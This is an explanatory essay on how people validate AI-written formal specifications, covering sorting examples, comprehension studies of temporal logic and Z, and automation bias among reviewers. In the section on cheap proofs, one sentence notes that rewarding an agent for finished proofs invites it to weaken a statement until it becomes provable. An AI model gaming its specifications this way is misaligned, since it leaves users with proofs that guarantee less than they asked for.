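# Human validation of machine-generated formal specifications

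## Formal specifications and the check that only a person can make

A formal specification states what a program or a theorem must guarantee, in language exact enough for a machine to check. Engineers verify programs against specifications, derive tests from them and generate code from them, according to *Specification Engineering*, a report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues on a September 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. AI systems now write specifications too, often together with the code and the proof. The person who asked for the software then has to decide whether the specification matches what they wanted.

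Suppose somebody asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers. Their request in ordinary language is the requirement. The specification is a formal version of that request, written as a condition on the program's output. The code does the sorting, and the proof is a series of logical steps showing that the code satisfies the condition for every list it could receive. Verification means checking, by proof or by test, that the code meets the specification, and validation means checking that the specification matches what the person wanted.

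A machine can take over verification because code and specification are both formal objects. A proof checker, such as the core of the proof language Lean, goes through a proof and rejects it at the first invalid step, regardless of who or what wrote it. Validation compares a formal object with what a person wants. Donaldson (2026) points out in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, which includes the theorem statement and all the definitions it depends on. A program can therefore be proved to meet its specification and still not do what the person wanted.

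### Sorting a list

Requiring a sorting program's output to be in increasing order is not enough to specify sorting, though most people would describe the task that way. Formally, the requirement is that for any two positions i and j in the output, if i comes before j, then the item at i is no larger than the item at j. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this condition, because an empty list has no two items to be out of order. *Week 9*, a chapter of an online course in Lean, uses this example to make the point.

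Requiring the output to have the same length as the input doesn't help much. *Another classic mis-specification*, a slide from a University of Washington course, gives a one-line program that overwrites the array with the numbers 1 to n. The result has the right length and is in order, but it no longer contains the original data.

The fix is to also require that the output be a permutation of the input. *Lecture 3.2*, from a Northeastern University course, expresses this by requiring that every value occur as many times in the output as in the input. If the specification required only that the same values appear, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and lose an item.

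Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes the quality of a specification in terms of soundness and completeness. A sound specification accepts every correct behaviour, and a complete one rejects every incorrect behaviour. A specification can also be vacuous, meaning that programs satisfy it trivially and it guarantees nothing of interest. The examples below apply these terms to several attempts at the sorting specification.

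| Attempt | Sound? | Complete? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Yes | No | Accepts an empty list for any input |
| In order, same length | Yes | No | Accepts 1, 2, 3 for the input 7, 9, 8 |
| In order, same values, ignoring how often each occurs | Yes | No | Accepts 1, 3 for the input 3, 1, 3 |
| Each item strictly larger than the one before, permutation of the input | No | Yes | Rejects 1, 3, 3 for the input 3, 1, 3 |
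| In order, permutation of the input | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| If the input has fewer than zero items, the output is in order | Yes | No | Vacuous: accepts any output at all |

Trying to prove a program correct usually exposes an unsound specification. No program can meet the "strictly larger" version on a list with repeated items, so the proof fails and somebody investigates. An incomplete specification isn't exposed this way, because the proof succeeds, and it becomes easier the more the specification leaves out. The vacuous version in the last row, for example, is sound and would take one line to prove.

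Vacuous specifications occur in practice. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a newsletter essay of March 2026, examines one that an AI system wrote for a data-sharing project. The specification defined an import as permitted if the policy allowed unsigned data or the data carried a signature. It then asserted, as a safety property, that an import is not permitted when the policy disallows unsigned data and the data carry no signature. This property only restates the definition, so it would hold whatever the rest of the system did. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reproduces a mathematical case. An AI translator received a deliberately false step, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45), and made x a natural number when writing the step in Lean. The false step became a provable theorem because no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from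 an impossible premise.

Most gaps are less drastic than that, and they remain in code that has passed its proofs. In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, Swamy and Lahiri (2026) re-examined a library of textbook algorithms that AI agents had written and proved correct. Its insertion sort had the full two-part specification, plus a limit on the number of operations, but 8 of the library's 52 algorithms had specification gaps. For instance, the specification for inserting an item into a hash table allowed the operation to report failure when the table was full but didn't require it to succeed when there was room, so a program that always reported failure and inserted nothing would have passed. Swamy and Lahiri found the 8 with small concrete tests and think it quite possible that the tests missed others.

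Even the two-part sorting specification in the fifth row of the table is complete only for some people. Someone sorting a year of payments by date may expect payments made on the same day to stay in their original order. Programmers call this a stable sort. The specification does not require it, so it is incomplete for anyone who wants one.

### Why a machine cannot settle it alone

Soundness and completeness depend on which behaviours are correct, and that depends on what the person wanted. Lahiri writes that a specification has no oracle (no independent source of right answers) other than the user, whose intent "exists only in the user's head".

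Lahiri gives the example of the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader would return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number. Another would return 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that occurs more than once. Both readings are reasonable, and it is easy to write a sound and complete specification for either. A language model typically picks the first, and no proof could reveal the mistake to a user who meant the second.

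For conventional requests, this problem is partly a passing weakness of language models. A good model asked for a sorting specification will very likely produce the right one, so the person's check adds little. But Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, argue that even a perfect model would leave some decisions to a person. They imagine a developer who needs a pattern that recognises the countries of "North America". The developer has to choose whether to include the Caribbean, and even the list of the world's countries is politically disputed. Such questions have no canonical answer for a model to learn. On their account, as models improve, people will spend less effort rejecting plainly wrong specifications and more on edge cases and choosing between plausible readings. For example, a request for a pattern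 that matches dates will still leave open whether the day or the month comes first.

Their second argument concerns redundancy. Verification catches errors because somebody has stated the same thing twice, once as code and once as a specification, and the two can disagree. When a system generates both from a single prompt, there is no independent second statement, so the code will match the specification and both may be wrong in the same way. Only something outside the process can expose the error, and a person's judgement is the obvious candidate.

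Machines can still help with validation. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for the verification company Runtime Verification, separate two questions that a proof checker leaves open. The first is whether the formal model represents the real program, which engineers can largely check automatically, for example by running both on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. The second is whether the specification states what people want. Here a machine can find contradictions, vacuous conditions and revealing examples, but it can only guess or ask which of two sensible readings of "remove duplicates" people intend. One Dagstuhl working group similarly called humans essential for comprehension, validation and choosing among alternatives. It wanted language models to generate and explain specifications, but not to judge them.

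The phrase "in the user's head" is a simplification, since people often don't know exactly what they want until a case forces them to decide. Prasad and colleagues allow for users who give contradictory judgements because they never settled the matter. Validation then requires users to decide some of what they want as well as check the specification. Chechik and colleagues concede that researchers understand little about what makes a specification "correct".

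### From tests to domain-specific languages

Lahiri arranges formal specifications on a spectrum, from partial ones that are easy to write to complete ones that take much more work.

Tests are among the easiest formal specifications to write. A test gives one input and the output it should produce. For example, the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should return 1, 3, 4, which is enough to distinguish the two readings of "remove duplicates". A test is formal because a machine can run it and get a definite pass or fail, but it covers only one input.

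Code contracts are conditions written in an ordinary programming language that the computer evaluates while the program runs. For the second reading of "remove duplicates", the contract has two lines: everything in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and everything that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. Conditions like these, which must hold when a function finishes, are called postconditions. A postcondition applies to any input, but it exposes an error only when a run triggers that error. Even so, Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real faults from large Java projects.

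Logical contracts state conditions in languages built for verification, such as Dafny, F* and Verus. The conditions can refer to all lists, or to quantities that exist only for the proof. Before the code runs, a program called a verifier proves that they hold for every possible input. The sorting specification in Lean and the insertion sort that Swamy and Lahiri examined fall into this category.

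Domain-specific languages are at the far end. These are small notations for one kind of task, in which the specification is complete enough for a tool to generate correct code from it. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, which turns the prose of internet standards into a formal description of a data format. A compiler then produces a provably correct parser from that description. This has been done for 20 network formats. Nobody has to compare the code with the specification any more, so the only remaining doubt about intent is whether the specification captures it.

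The levels can support one another, since a test can check a postcondition. They differ a good deal in how hard it is for a reviewer to judge whether a specification is right. Almost anyone can judge the test for "remove duplicates". Judging the postcondition takes some care, and judging a logical contract with nested definitions takes training.

### Cheap proofs, unchecked specifications

The distinction between verification and validation is old, but for a long time it mattered little outside research because verification took too much work for almost everyone. The seL4 operating-system kernel has 8,700 lines of code, and proving them correct took 20 person-years, which Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, works out at half a person-day per line. Reviewing a specification looked like little work by comparison.

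Proofs then became easier to produce. Language models suit this work because the proof checker rejects a bad proof and the model can try again. Donaldson, who had struggled for years to make formal verification scale, regards the leading models of late 2025 as a step change, and used one to complete a sizeable proof about random generation and Turing machines with no earlier experience of Lean. In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that the challenge would shift to defining the specification correctly, and by September 2026 Tolmach and Klaus described that shift as having already happened. In a keynote at PLDI, a programming languages conference, Kim (2026) called validation "the new bottleneck in AI" and observed that AI was also generating the specifications.

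That last change makes the problem harder. When engineers wrote their own specifications, they did much of the validation as they wrote. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes human effort as shifting from expressing an intent to confirming that somebody else has expressed it accurately. Kleppmann expected translation between ordinary and formal language to lose some subtleties but thought the risk manageable. The figures that Tolmach and Klaus have collected from other groups' research are less reassuring. In one study, 89.5% of an AI agent's graduate-level mathematical statements compiled in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, language models judging program specifications written for Verus missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Rewarding an agent for finished proofs also creates an incentive to weaken the statement until it becomes provable.

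### Meaningful and moderate

So a person has to check the specification. Prasad and colleagues require that the check asked of that person be both meaningful and moderate.

A check is meaningful only if the person can form a real judgement, and complex, abstract statements prevent that. Tired or hurried reviewers will approve them anyway, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Prasad and colleagues compare this to the way people click through security warnings. In their opening example, they asked GPT-5 for a regular expression, a compact formula describing a set of strings, that would recognise dates in the form day-month-year. The one-line answer looks competent but puts the month before the day, so it rejects 25-12-2026. They then asked for a version that admits only valid dates and got a formula several lines long, which accepts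 the bare string "15" as a date because of a misplaced grouping. Few developers would notice either fault by reading the formulas.

A moderate check doesn't require too much total work from the person. Even simple questions become tiring when there are many of them, and people make more errors as the number grows, so each answer has to settle a lot about the specification.

The two demands conflict because the questions that are easiest to judge tend to settle the least. Anybody can confirm that 3, 1, 2 should become 1, 2, 3. But the order-only specification also allows that output, and the program that overwrites its input with 1, 2, 3 also produces it, so the answer doesn't rule out the faulty specification. Checking every case this way is impractical, since there are a thousand possible lists of just three single digits. Asking whether the formula is right covers every case in one question,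 but people answer that question badly. It helps to ask easy questions whose answers still rule something out, such as whether 7, 9, 8 may become 1, 2, 3. PICK, the tool that Prasad and colleagues built, is designed to find such questions, but finding them takes some knowledge of how the specification might be wrong.

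## Reading the specification itself

The simplest way to have someone check a specification is to show it to them and ask whether it is right. This needs no extra tools, but it only works if they can read the specification well enough to notice when it is wrong.

Much of the research on this question uses temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how things may change over time. Engineers use it to state what robots, controllers and communicating programs must do. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". G means "always, from now on", F means "at some point, now or later", X means "at the next step" and U means "until".

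*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants an object delivered after every pickup. A natural first formula is G(pickup → F deliver), which means that whenever a pickup happens, a delivery happens at that moment or later.

This short formula guarantees less than it may appear to. One delivery is enough for any number of earlier pickups, and a robot that never picks anything up also satisfies the formula. Because F includes the present moment, the formula also allows a pickup and a delivery at the same instant, which the user in the example had explicitly rejected. Adding the operator X, as in G(pickup → X F deliver), rules that out.

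Language models can write such formulas from ordinary text. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) treats checking them as a central difficulty, because people without training in formal methods cannot easily tell whether a well-formed formula matches the requirement.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Researchers often describe formal specifications as "human-interpretable" and give this as a reason for using them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence and found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about temporal logic. None of the 25 tested whether anyone other than its authors could interpret a specification, so they ran an experiment themselves.

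The participants were 62 adults, some of them volunteers from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits to the operators above. For example, G with the limits 470 and 491, applied to z < 1.69, means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

Participants first learned the rules of a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, read an explanation of the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each of them then made 30 judgements, drawn at random from 60 cases. A case consisted of a starting position and a specification for the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to reach the flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

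- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

They also rated their confidence in each answer. Everybody received $5, plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best scorer received a $25 bonus.

The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give about 10. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have given about 15, which is higher than the participants' average.

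Siu and colleagues showed participants specifications as raw formulas, as indented English text with every symbol translated, or as decision trees. Contrary to their expectation, the format had no significant effect on accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the text. The text version had no symbols, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the whole problem.

Complexity had no significant effect either. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols and were nested two to four levels deep. Errors rose slightly with complexity, and Siu and colleagues think stronger factors may have masked its effect. All the specifications were simple compared with what most mobile robots would need.

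People who knew more about formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was modest (0.28) and scores within that group varied a lot. The 13 participants classed as familiar with formal methods were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. So asking reviewers how sure they were would not have shown which approvals needed a second look.

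### Affirmation bias

Accuracy depended on whether the specification was valid, which the averages don't show. Participants were more often right than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues call this affirmation bias, the tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is.

They suggest that many participants stopped after finding one winning plan. Such a reader finds a winning route on the grid, sees that the specification allows it and answers "valid". This shows only that the specification can be satisfied. It is valid only if every plan it allows wins, and to test that, the reader has to look for a losing route that it also allows. The order-only sorting specification would pass the same kind of inspection, since it accepts every correctly sorted list.

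Siu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They also cite older psychological findings that people take longer to process negative information than positive and would rather avoid the effort.

This bias is a serious problem for validation because it lets through specifications that allow a losing plan. Such specifications are incomplete, and proofs do not expose that fault. By contrast, a machine can often detect automatically that no plan can satisfy a specification. The participants were therefore worst at the part of the job that most needs a person. In practice, automation bias could make this worse, since reviewers may also trust the system that wrote the specification.

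The experiment has several limits, most of which Siu and colleagues discuss. The task was new even to the specialists, who often use specifications but rarely check them by hand. Thirteen people are too few to settle how well specialists do. A wrong approval cost a participant 67 cents, whereas in real use it could cause an accident, and people might read more carefully if they knew of that risk. Participants also did not know beforehand how many of the specifications would be faulty, while someone who had worked with a system for months would have some idea. For these reasons, Siu and colleagues do not apply the 45% figure to real robots.

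Some of the mistakes may also have come from planning routes on a grid rather than from reading logic. That is a fair objection to calling this a reading test, but less of one to calling it a validation test, because a reviewer always has to work out what a specification would allow in the world.

### Earlier studies with better results

Earlier experiments produced much higher scores. Several used Z, a specification notation built on set theory and logic. Vinter (1998), in *Evaluating formal specifications*, tested whether people reading Z make the same reasoning errors that psychologists have found with ordinary language.

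*Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot) describes four experiments with 120 people, who had used Z for more than four years on average. In the experiment on if-then rules, participants read a short specification and chose what followed from it. One specification had the rule that if the cooler temperature is above the maximum, the reactor status is not OK. Participants learned that the status was not OK and had to choose what this implied about the temperature. The right answer is "nothing", because the status could be not OK for some other reason.

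Participants got 90% of these tasks right when the rules described realistic systems like the reactor, and 79% when they described coloured shapes. People with more years of Z experience did better. But on the worst version of the reactor-type question, up to 45% drew the tempting conclusion. In an earlier pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating one simple piece of Z into English.

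The way a rule was written also made a difference. Vinter and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results and applied it to a missile system with the rule "if the current position is not the target, report a miss". A reader who sees the report "hit" has to reason backwards to conclude that the missile is at its target. The model predicted that an expert would fail to do so 4.4% of the time. If the rule is rewritten as "if the report is a hit, the current position is the target", the predicted failure rate falls to 0.5%. These figures are rough, because the model accounted for only 18% of the variation in the answers. But they suggest that rewriting a specification can help readers, even though changing its format did not help in the capture-the-flag experiment.

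Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, were more optimistic. They tested 25 students near the end of a university course on Z. The students correctly answered 89% of the questions about mathematical symbols, 79% of those about if-then rules and 63% of those about incomplete descriptions of an operation. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer concluded that about two months of modest training is enough for people to understand specifications, and that only nested if-then rules cause real trouble (66% correct). Siu and colleagues reply that these readers were all in the middle of a course on the subject, and that they scored best on the questions about symbols.

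The 63% is the most relevant figure for validation. If a Z specification of an operation doesn't mention a variable, that variable may have any value afterwards, whereas a variable that a program statement doesn't mention keeps its old value. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think that the students read the specifications as if they were programs and didn't notice the gap because they had filled it with a sensible assumption. A reviewer who does this will miss the sort of fault that Swamy and Lahiri found in the hash table, where the specification never required an insertion to succeed. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer advise that an operation's specification should cover every situation.

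### What people get wrong in temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the work in *Little Tricky Logic* after a research talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, though the audience had some knowledge of LTL. Over two years, the team surveyed students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL.

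Students in one year's class got 23% of their answers wrong when they described a short formula in English, compared with 24% for the next year's class and 15% for the researchers. When they translated English into a formula, the error rates were 47%, 47% and 28%. Reading was much easier than writing, which is encouraging if AI systems are to do the writing. But around one description in five was still wrong, even though the formulas were tiny and were about three coloured lights or a toy locomotive.

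The errors tend to recur. For example, the formula "red U green" requires red to stay on until green comes on, and requires green to come on eventually. Half of the students in one class, and nine of the eleven in the next, showed signs of missing the second requirement and thinking that red could stay on forever.

The formula red → X X X red means only that if red is on at the start, it is on again three steps later. Several readers also assumed an "always" that wasn't there and took the formula as a rule for every moment. A reviewer who makes this mistake will approve a specification that covers only the start of a run, believing that it covers the whole run.

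Another formula requires that whenever a red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. A light that never comes on satisfies this formula, but eight answers described the formula as a red light that blinks forever. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias. They think people might have avoided the error if the question had also asked for one run that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

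*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a 2024 follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, draws on more than 3,000 answers from five further surveys. Three of the surveys mainly tested a version of LTL for runs that end. The table shows the share of wrong answers for three kinds of task.

| Who answered | Describing a formula in words | Judging whether one run satisfies a formula | Writing a formula |
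|---|---|---|---|
| UK students with LTL lectures, 2023 | 16% | 2% | 21% |
| UK students with LTL lectures, 2024 | 16% | 3% | 25% |
| Researchers at a temporal-logic symposium | 20% | 8% | 34% |
| US students before their LTL lecture | 48% | 27% | 66% |
| US students after one LTL lecture, harder questions | 39% | 20% | 63% |

In every group, people were far better at judging a single run than at describing the formula. Part of this gap arises because judging a run is a yes-or-no question, so a guess is right half the time, while a description has to be right in every detail. A correct judgement about one run also gives much less information about the formula than a correct description does.

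The researchers in the third row had deep expertise in this kind of logic, though many were answering in a 15-minute slot at a conference. Some of them, and some students, misread the blinking formula when a question applied it to runs that end. Seven answers described a light that goes on, off and on again. But the only finite runs that satisfy the formula are those in which red never comes on, because each red needs another red two steps later and the run eventually stops. Somebody who wanted a blinking light could read and approve this formula and get a system that is never allowed to switch the light on.

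Training may reduce such errors. The Brown University group behind these surveys used its findings in *LTL Tutor*, an online system that looks for each learner's misconceptions and adapts its exercises to them.

### Why the scores differ so much

Trained readers got roughly 75% to 90% of the answers right in most of these reading studies, compared with 45% for participants in the capture-the-flag experiment. Training explains some of the difference. All participants in the Z studies had learned the notation, as had nearly everybody in the LTL surveys, while most of those in the capture-the-flag experiment had no background in formal methods. That experiment also had three possible answers, so a guess was less likely to be right than on a yes-or-no question.

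The larger difference is in what the researchers asked participants. Vinter and colleagues asked what follows from one rule. Greenman and colleagues asked what a formula means, or whether one run satisfies it. Siu and colleagues asked whether everything the specification allows is acceptable. A reader can understand each line and still overlook a case that no line forbids. Siu and colleagues argue that their question is closer to practice, because an operator is more likely to check a set of rules for a given use than to compare individual runs with a formula.

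They also found signs of affirmation bias in the easier task. When they re-analysed the 2022 survey data, correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every condition except one, where the run violated the formula. So even students taking a logic course, with only a single run to consider, found it harder to notice a violation than to confirm a match.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a more favourable result with untrained people. Participants used a guided interface to ask about the behaviour of a simulated car. A query described how a stretch of driving should start and end and what constraints should hold in between, and the interface translated it into temporal logic. Most participants understood the queries, but a common cause of error was ignoring the constraints. In one question, every answer fitted the start and the end, and only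 the constraint identified the right one. As in the game, readers checked that the behaviour reached the right outcome and paid less attention to what was allowed on the way.

### Practitioners and reader ratings

People who verify software for a living read specifications to check them, and some are uneasy about it. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 practitioners from universities and companies and analysed 29 of the interviews. When asked how they checked their results, one participant warned that even after a successful proof "you have to know that your specification is good". Some relied on unguided manual review, which Brugger and colleagues describe as difficult and error-prone. One interviewee said that "specifications are harder to understand than the code". Others compared the specification with existing documentation or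 concrete test cases.

These are opinions, and a few of them come from a single person. But 17 of the 30 interviewees help to develop verification tools that they use, so they have more reason than most to think well of formal specifications. Of the 29 whose interviews Brugger and colleagues analysed, 15 also found it hard to communicate with people outside the field. A common solution was to show those people concrete examples and counterexamples.

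Researchers who build specification generators sometimes ask readers to rate the output and use the ratings as evidence of quality. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a tool that uses language models to write specifications for C programs. The raters were 17 graduate students who had taken courses on the specification language. For each of 14 functions, they saw the code with five specifications: one from SpecSyn, three from older tools (SpecGen, Preguss and AutoSpec) and one written by people. Without knowing which was which, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much each specification helped them understand the program and how well it captured what the program is meant to do.

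For the second question, SpecSyn averaged 4.07, the human-written specifications 3.95 and SpecGen 3.92, with no significant differences among the three. Preguss averaged 2.93 and AutoSpec 1.62. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that SpecSyn's specifications are meaningful and useful to people as well as formally verifiable.

The students could clearly recognise poor specifications, but their ratings did not separate SpecSyn from SpecGen. A machine check did. Ma and colleagues had used a verifier to measure how many of each tool's statements were correct for the code, and how much of the human-written specifications they covered. On a benchmark of 50 programs, with GPT-5 as the underlying model, 97% of SpecSyn's statements were correct and they covered 76% of the human-written ones, compared with 83% and 60% for SpecGen. About one in six of SpecGen's statements was wrong, yet the students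 rated its specifications about as highly as those written by people.

The comparison isn't exact, because Ma and colleagues chose the 14 functions from those for which every tool had produced a specification, and SpecGen's output may have been better on them than on the whole benchmark. A high rating is also weak evidence that a specification is right. The students never had to find a fault, and an incomplete specification can look accurate and be pleasant to read. In the capture-the-flag experiment, too, neither people's confidence nor their preference for the text format was associated with better accuracy. A more informative test would put known faults into some specifications and count how many the readers find.

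## Why reviewers approve without checking, and what counters it

People who can read a specification may still approve it without reading it properly. Researchers have studied this mostly among pilots, doctors and computer users, and lately among programmers who work with AI. Very little of the evidence comes from formal specifications. Siu and colleagues had people judge formal specifications and found affirmation bias, but did not measure how far those people deferred to a machine. Designers of specification reviews therefore have to borrow findings from other fields, some of which fit better than others.

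### Automation bias and automation complacency

Automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, is reduced monitoring of a machine that usually works. If an AI system labels each new specification "matches the request", a reviewer who approves one because of the label shows automation bias, while a reviewer who used to open every specification and now opens one in ten because the earlier ones were all fine shows complacency.

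Researchers used to treat complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and explained them with a single theory based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with watching the machine for their attention.

Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission in *Automation*, a report for NASA. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not detect it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's advice without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information.

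Reviewers of specifications can make errors of both omission and commission. Suppose an AI system lists three points to check in the hash-table specification, and none of them is whether an insertion must succeed when there is room. A reviewer who approves the specification after checking only those points makes an error of omission. Or suppose the system describes a formula as accepting day-month-year dates, but a test result on the same screen shows it rejecting 25-12-2026. Approving that formula is an error of commission.

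### An experiment with an imperfect aid

Skitka tested 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. Their main task was to keep a moving target centred with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their plane passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Each student completed eight trials of just over eight minutes, with 100 of these events in total.

Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid did not announce six of the events, and for six others it recommended a response that the gauges or the map contradicted.

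Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%), while students with the aid missed 2.44 (41%). Students with the aid also followed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The correct information was on the screen the whole time. Skitka considers two explanations for the errors of commission. The students may not have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked but given more weight to the aid. Designing a review to display the evidence more prominently would help only if people had failed to look.

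The students who used the aid estimated, on average, that it announced 81% of events. It actually announced 94%, so overestimating the aid did not cause their errors. Those who made more errors tended to agree that the aid improved their accuracy and that it let them hand over responsibility for the task. So people can know that a machine makes mistakes and still leave the checking to it.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. Similarly, AI-written specifications might be better on average than the ones people write themselves, but their remaining faults might get past reviewers more easily.

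### Why approving everything can seem reasonable

The simulator combined a mostly reliable machine with a demanding task that competed for attention. Reviewers of specifications usually also have other work, and checking a specification takes far longer than glancing at a gauge.

Careful checking is harder to justify when faults are rare. Suppose 2 in every 100 specifications are faulty, and a careful check takes ten minutes and finds half of the faults. Checking all 100 would take almost 17 hours and find one fault. A reviewer who approves them all without checking is right about 98 of them, and may not hear about the other two for months. Each approval that causes no trouble also makes the next one feel safer.

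Approving without checking is sometimes rational. Spending 17 hours to find a fault isn't worthwhile if the fault would take an hour to repair, but it is if the fault could cause a plane to crash. But reviewers often settle into a habit that suits minor faults and then apply it to serious ones.

### Warnings and alerts

Reviewers can approve without checking even when the questions are easy. When a question comes up often and nearly always has the same answer, people begin to give that answer automatically. Psychologists call the underlying process habituation, a weakening response to something that recurs.

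Habituation can spread from one message to another. In an online experiment reported in *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) found that people who had got used to a frequent notification unrelated to security paid less attention to a security warning they saw only once, and were less likely to obey it. The effect was stronger when the warning resembled the notification, and they attribute it to this resemblance rather than to tiredness. Reviewers might similarly pay less attention to an important question about a specification if it appears in the same kind of box as twenty trivial ones before it.

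Hospitals have measured the effects of repeated alerts for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the computer may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination with another drug, but the doctor can override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020, or 92.2%. The most common reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended.

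Doctors and researchers call this alert fatigue. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, another systematic review, quotes a definition of it as becoming less responsive to a type of alert after repeated exposure. The review also cites a study of two large medical centres, where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless, because many alerts are irrelevant. In most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors later judged whether the overrides were appropriate. Some results from one of these studies, by Nanji and colleagues, show how little we can learn from the override rate.

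| Type of alert | Alerts that doctors overrode | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Kidney-related advice | 78% | 12% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney-related advice about equally often, but nearly all the allergy overrides were right and nearly all the kidney-related ones were wrong. Similarly, if a reviewer approves 95% of specifications, the reviewer could be inattentive, or 95% of the specifications could be good.

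The comparison with medicine has a limit. Clinical alerts interrupt people who have already decided what to do, and false alarms teach them to ignore the machine. In a specification review, the machine's output is usually presented as correct, and reviewers learn to trust it. In both cases, though, people learn that stopping to check rarely changes anything.

### Programmers who work with AI

Like reviewers of AI-written specifications, programmers increasingly judge work that an AI system has produced. For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 student and professional developers work on their own projects for an hour each while thinking aloud. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions and labelled those that seemed to involve a cognitive bias. They found at least one bias in 456 of the 808 actions that involved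 a language model (56.4%), compared with 44% of the other actions (calculated from their counts).

The most common type of bias in the language-model actions was a preference for immediate results over long-term quality (19.3%). The next was a preference for suggestions from an automated source without evidence that they were better, a category that includes automation bias (12.6%, among 10 of the 14 developers). One developer building a web dashboard asked ChatGPT for a complete program and pasted it in without reading it. When it failed, he switched to another AI tool and pasted in its answers the same way until one ran without an error. A reviewer could make the same mistake by accepting a specification just because a proof was completed.

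These percentages reflect how researchers interpreted behaviour and are not error rates. Thanking a chatbot, for example, could count as a bias because it treats the tool as a person. Developers later undid 29.8% of the biased actions involving a language model, close to the 29.5% for all such actions. This may mean that many of the biases did no harm, or that developers did not notice the harm, since people only undo mistakes they find.

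The closest evidence to specification review concerns implementation plans, which a coding agent (an AI system that edits and runs code by itself) can write before starting work to describe its proposed changes. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) interviewed 10 practitioners about how they review these plans. Six described skimming them, limiting the time they spent or moving straight past them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

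These practitioners often accepted a plan because they could reverse the changes later or expected to inspect the code. One of them spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. With verified software, people may skip that later inspection because a proof has replaced it. Quick approval would then be much riskier for specifications than for plans, since it might be the last human check.

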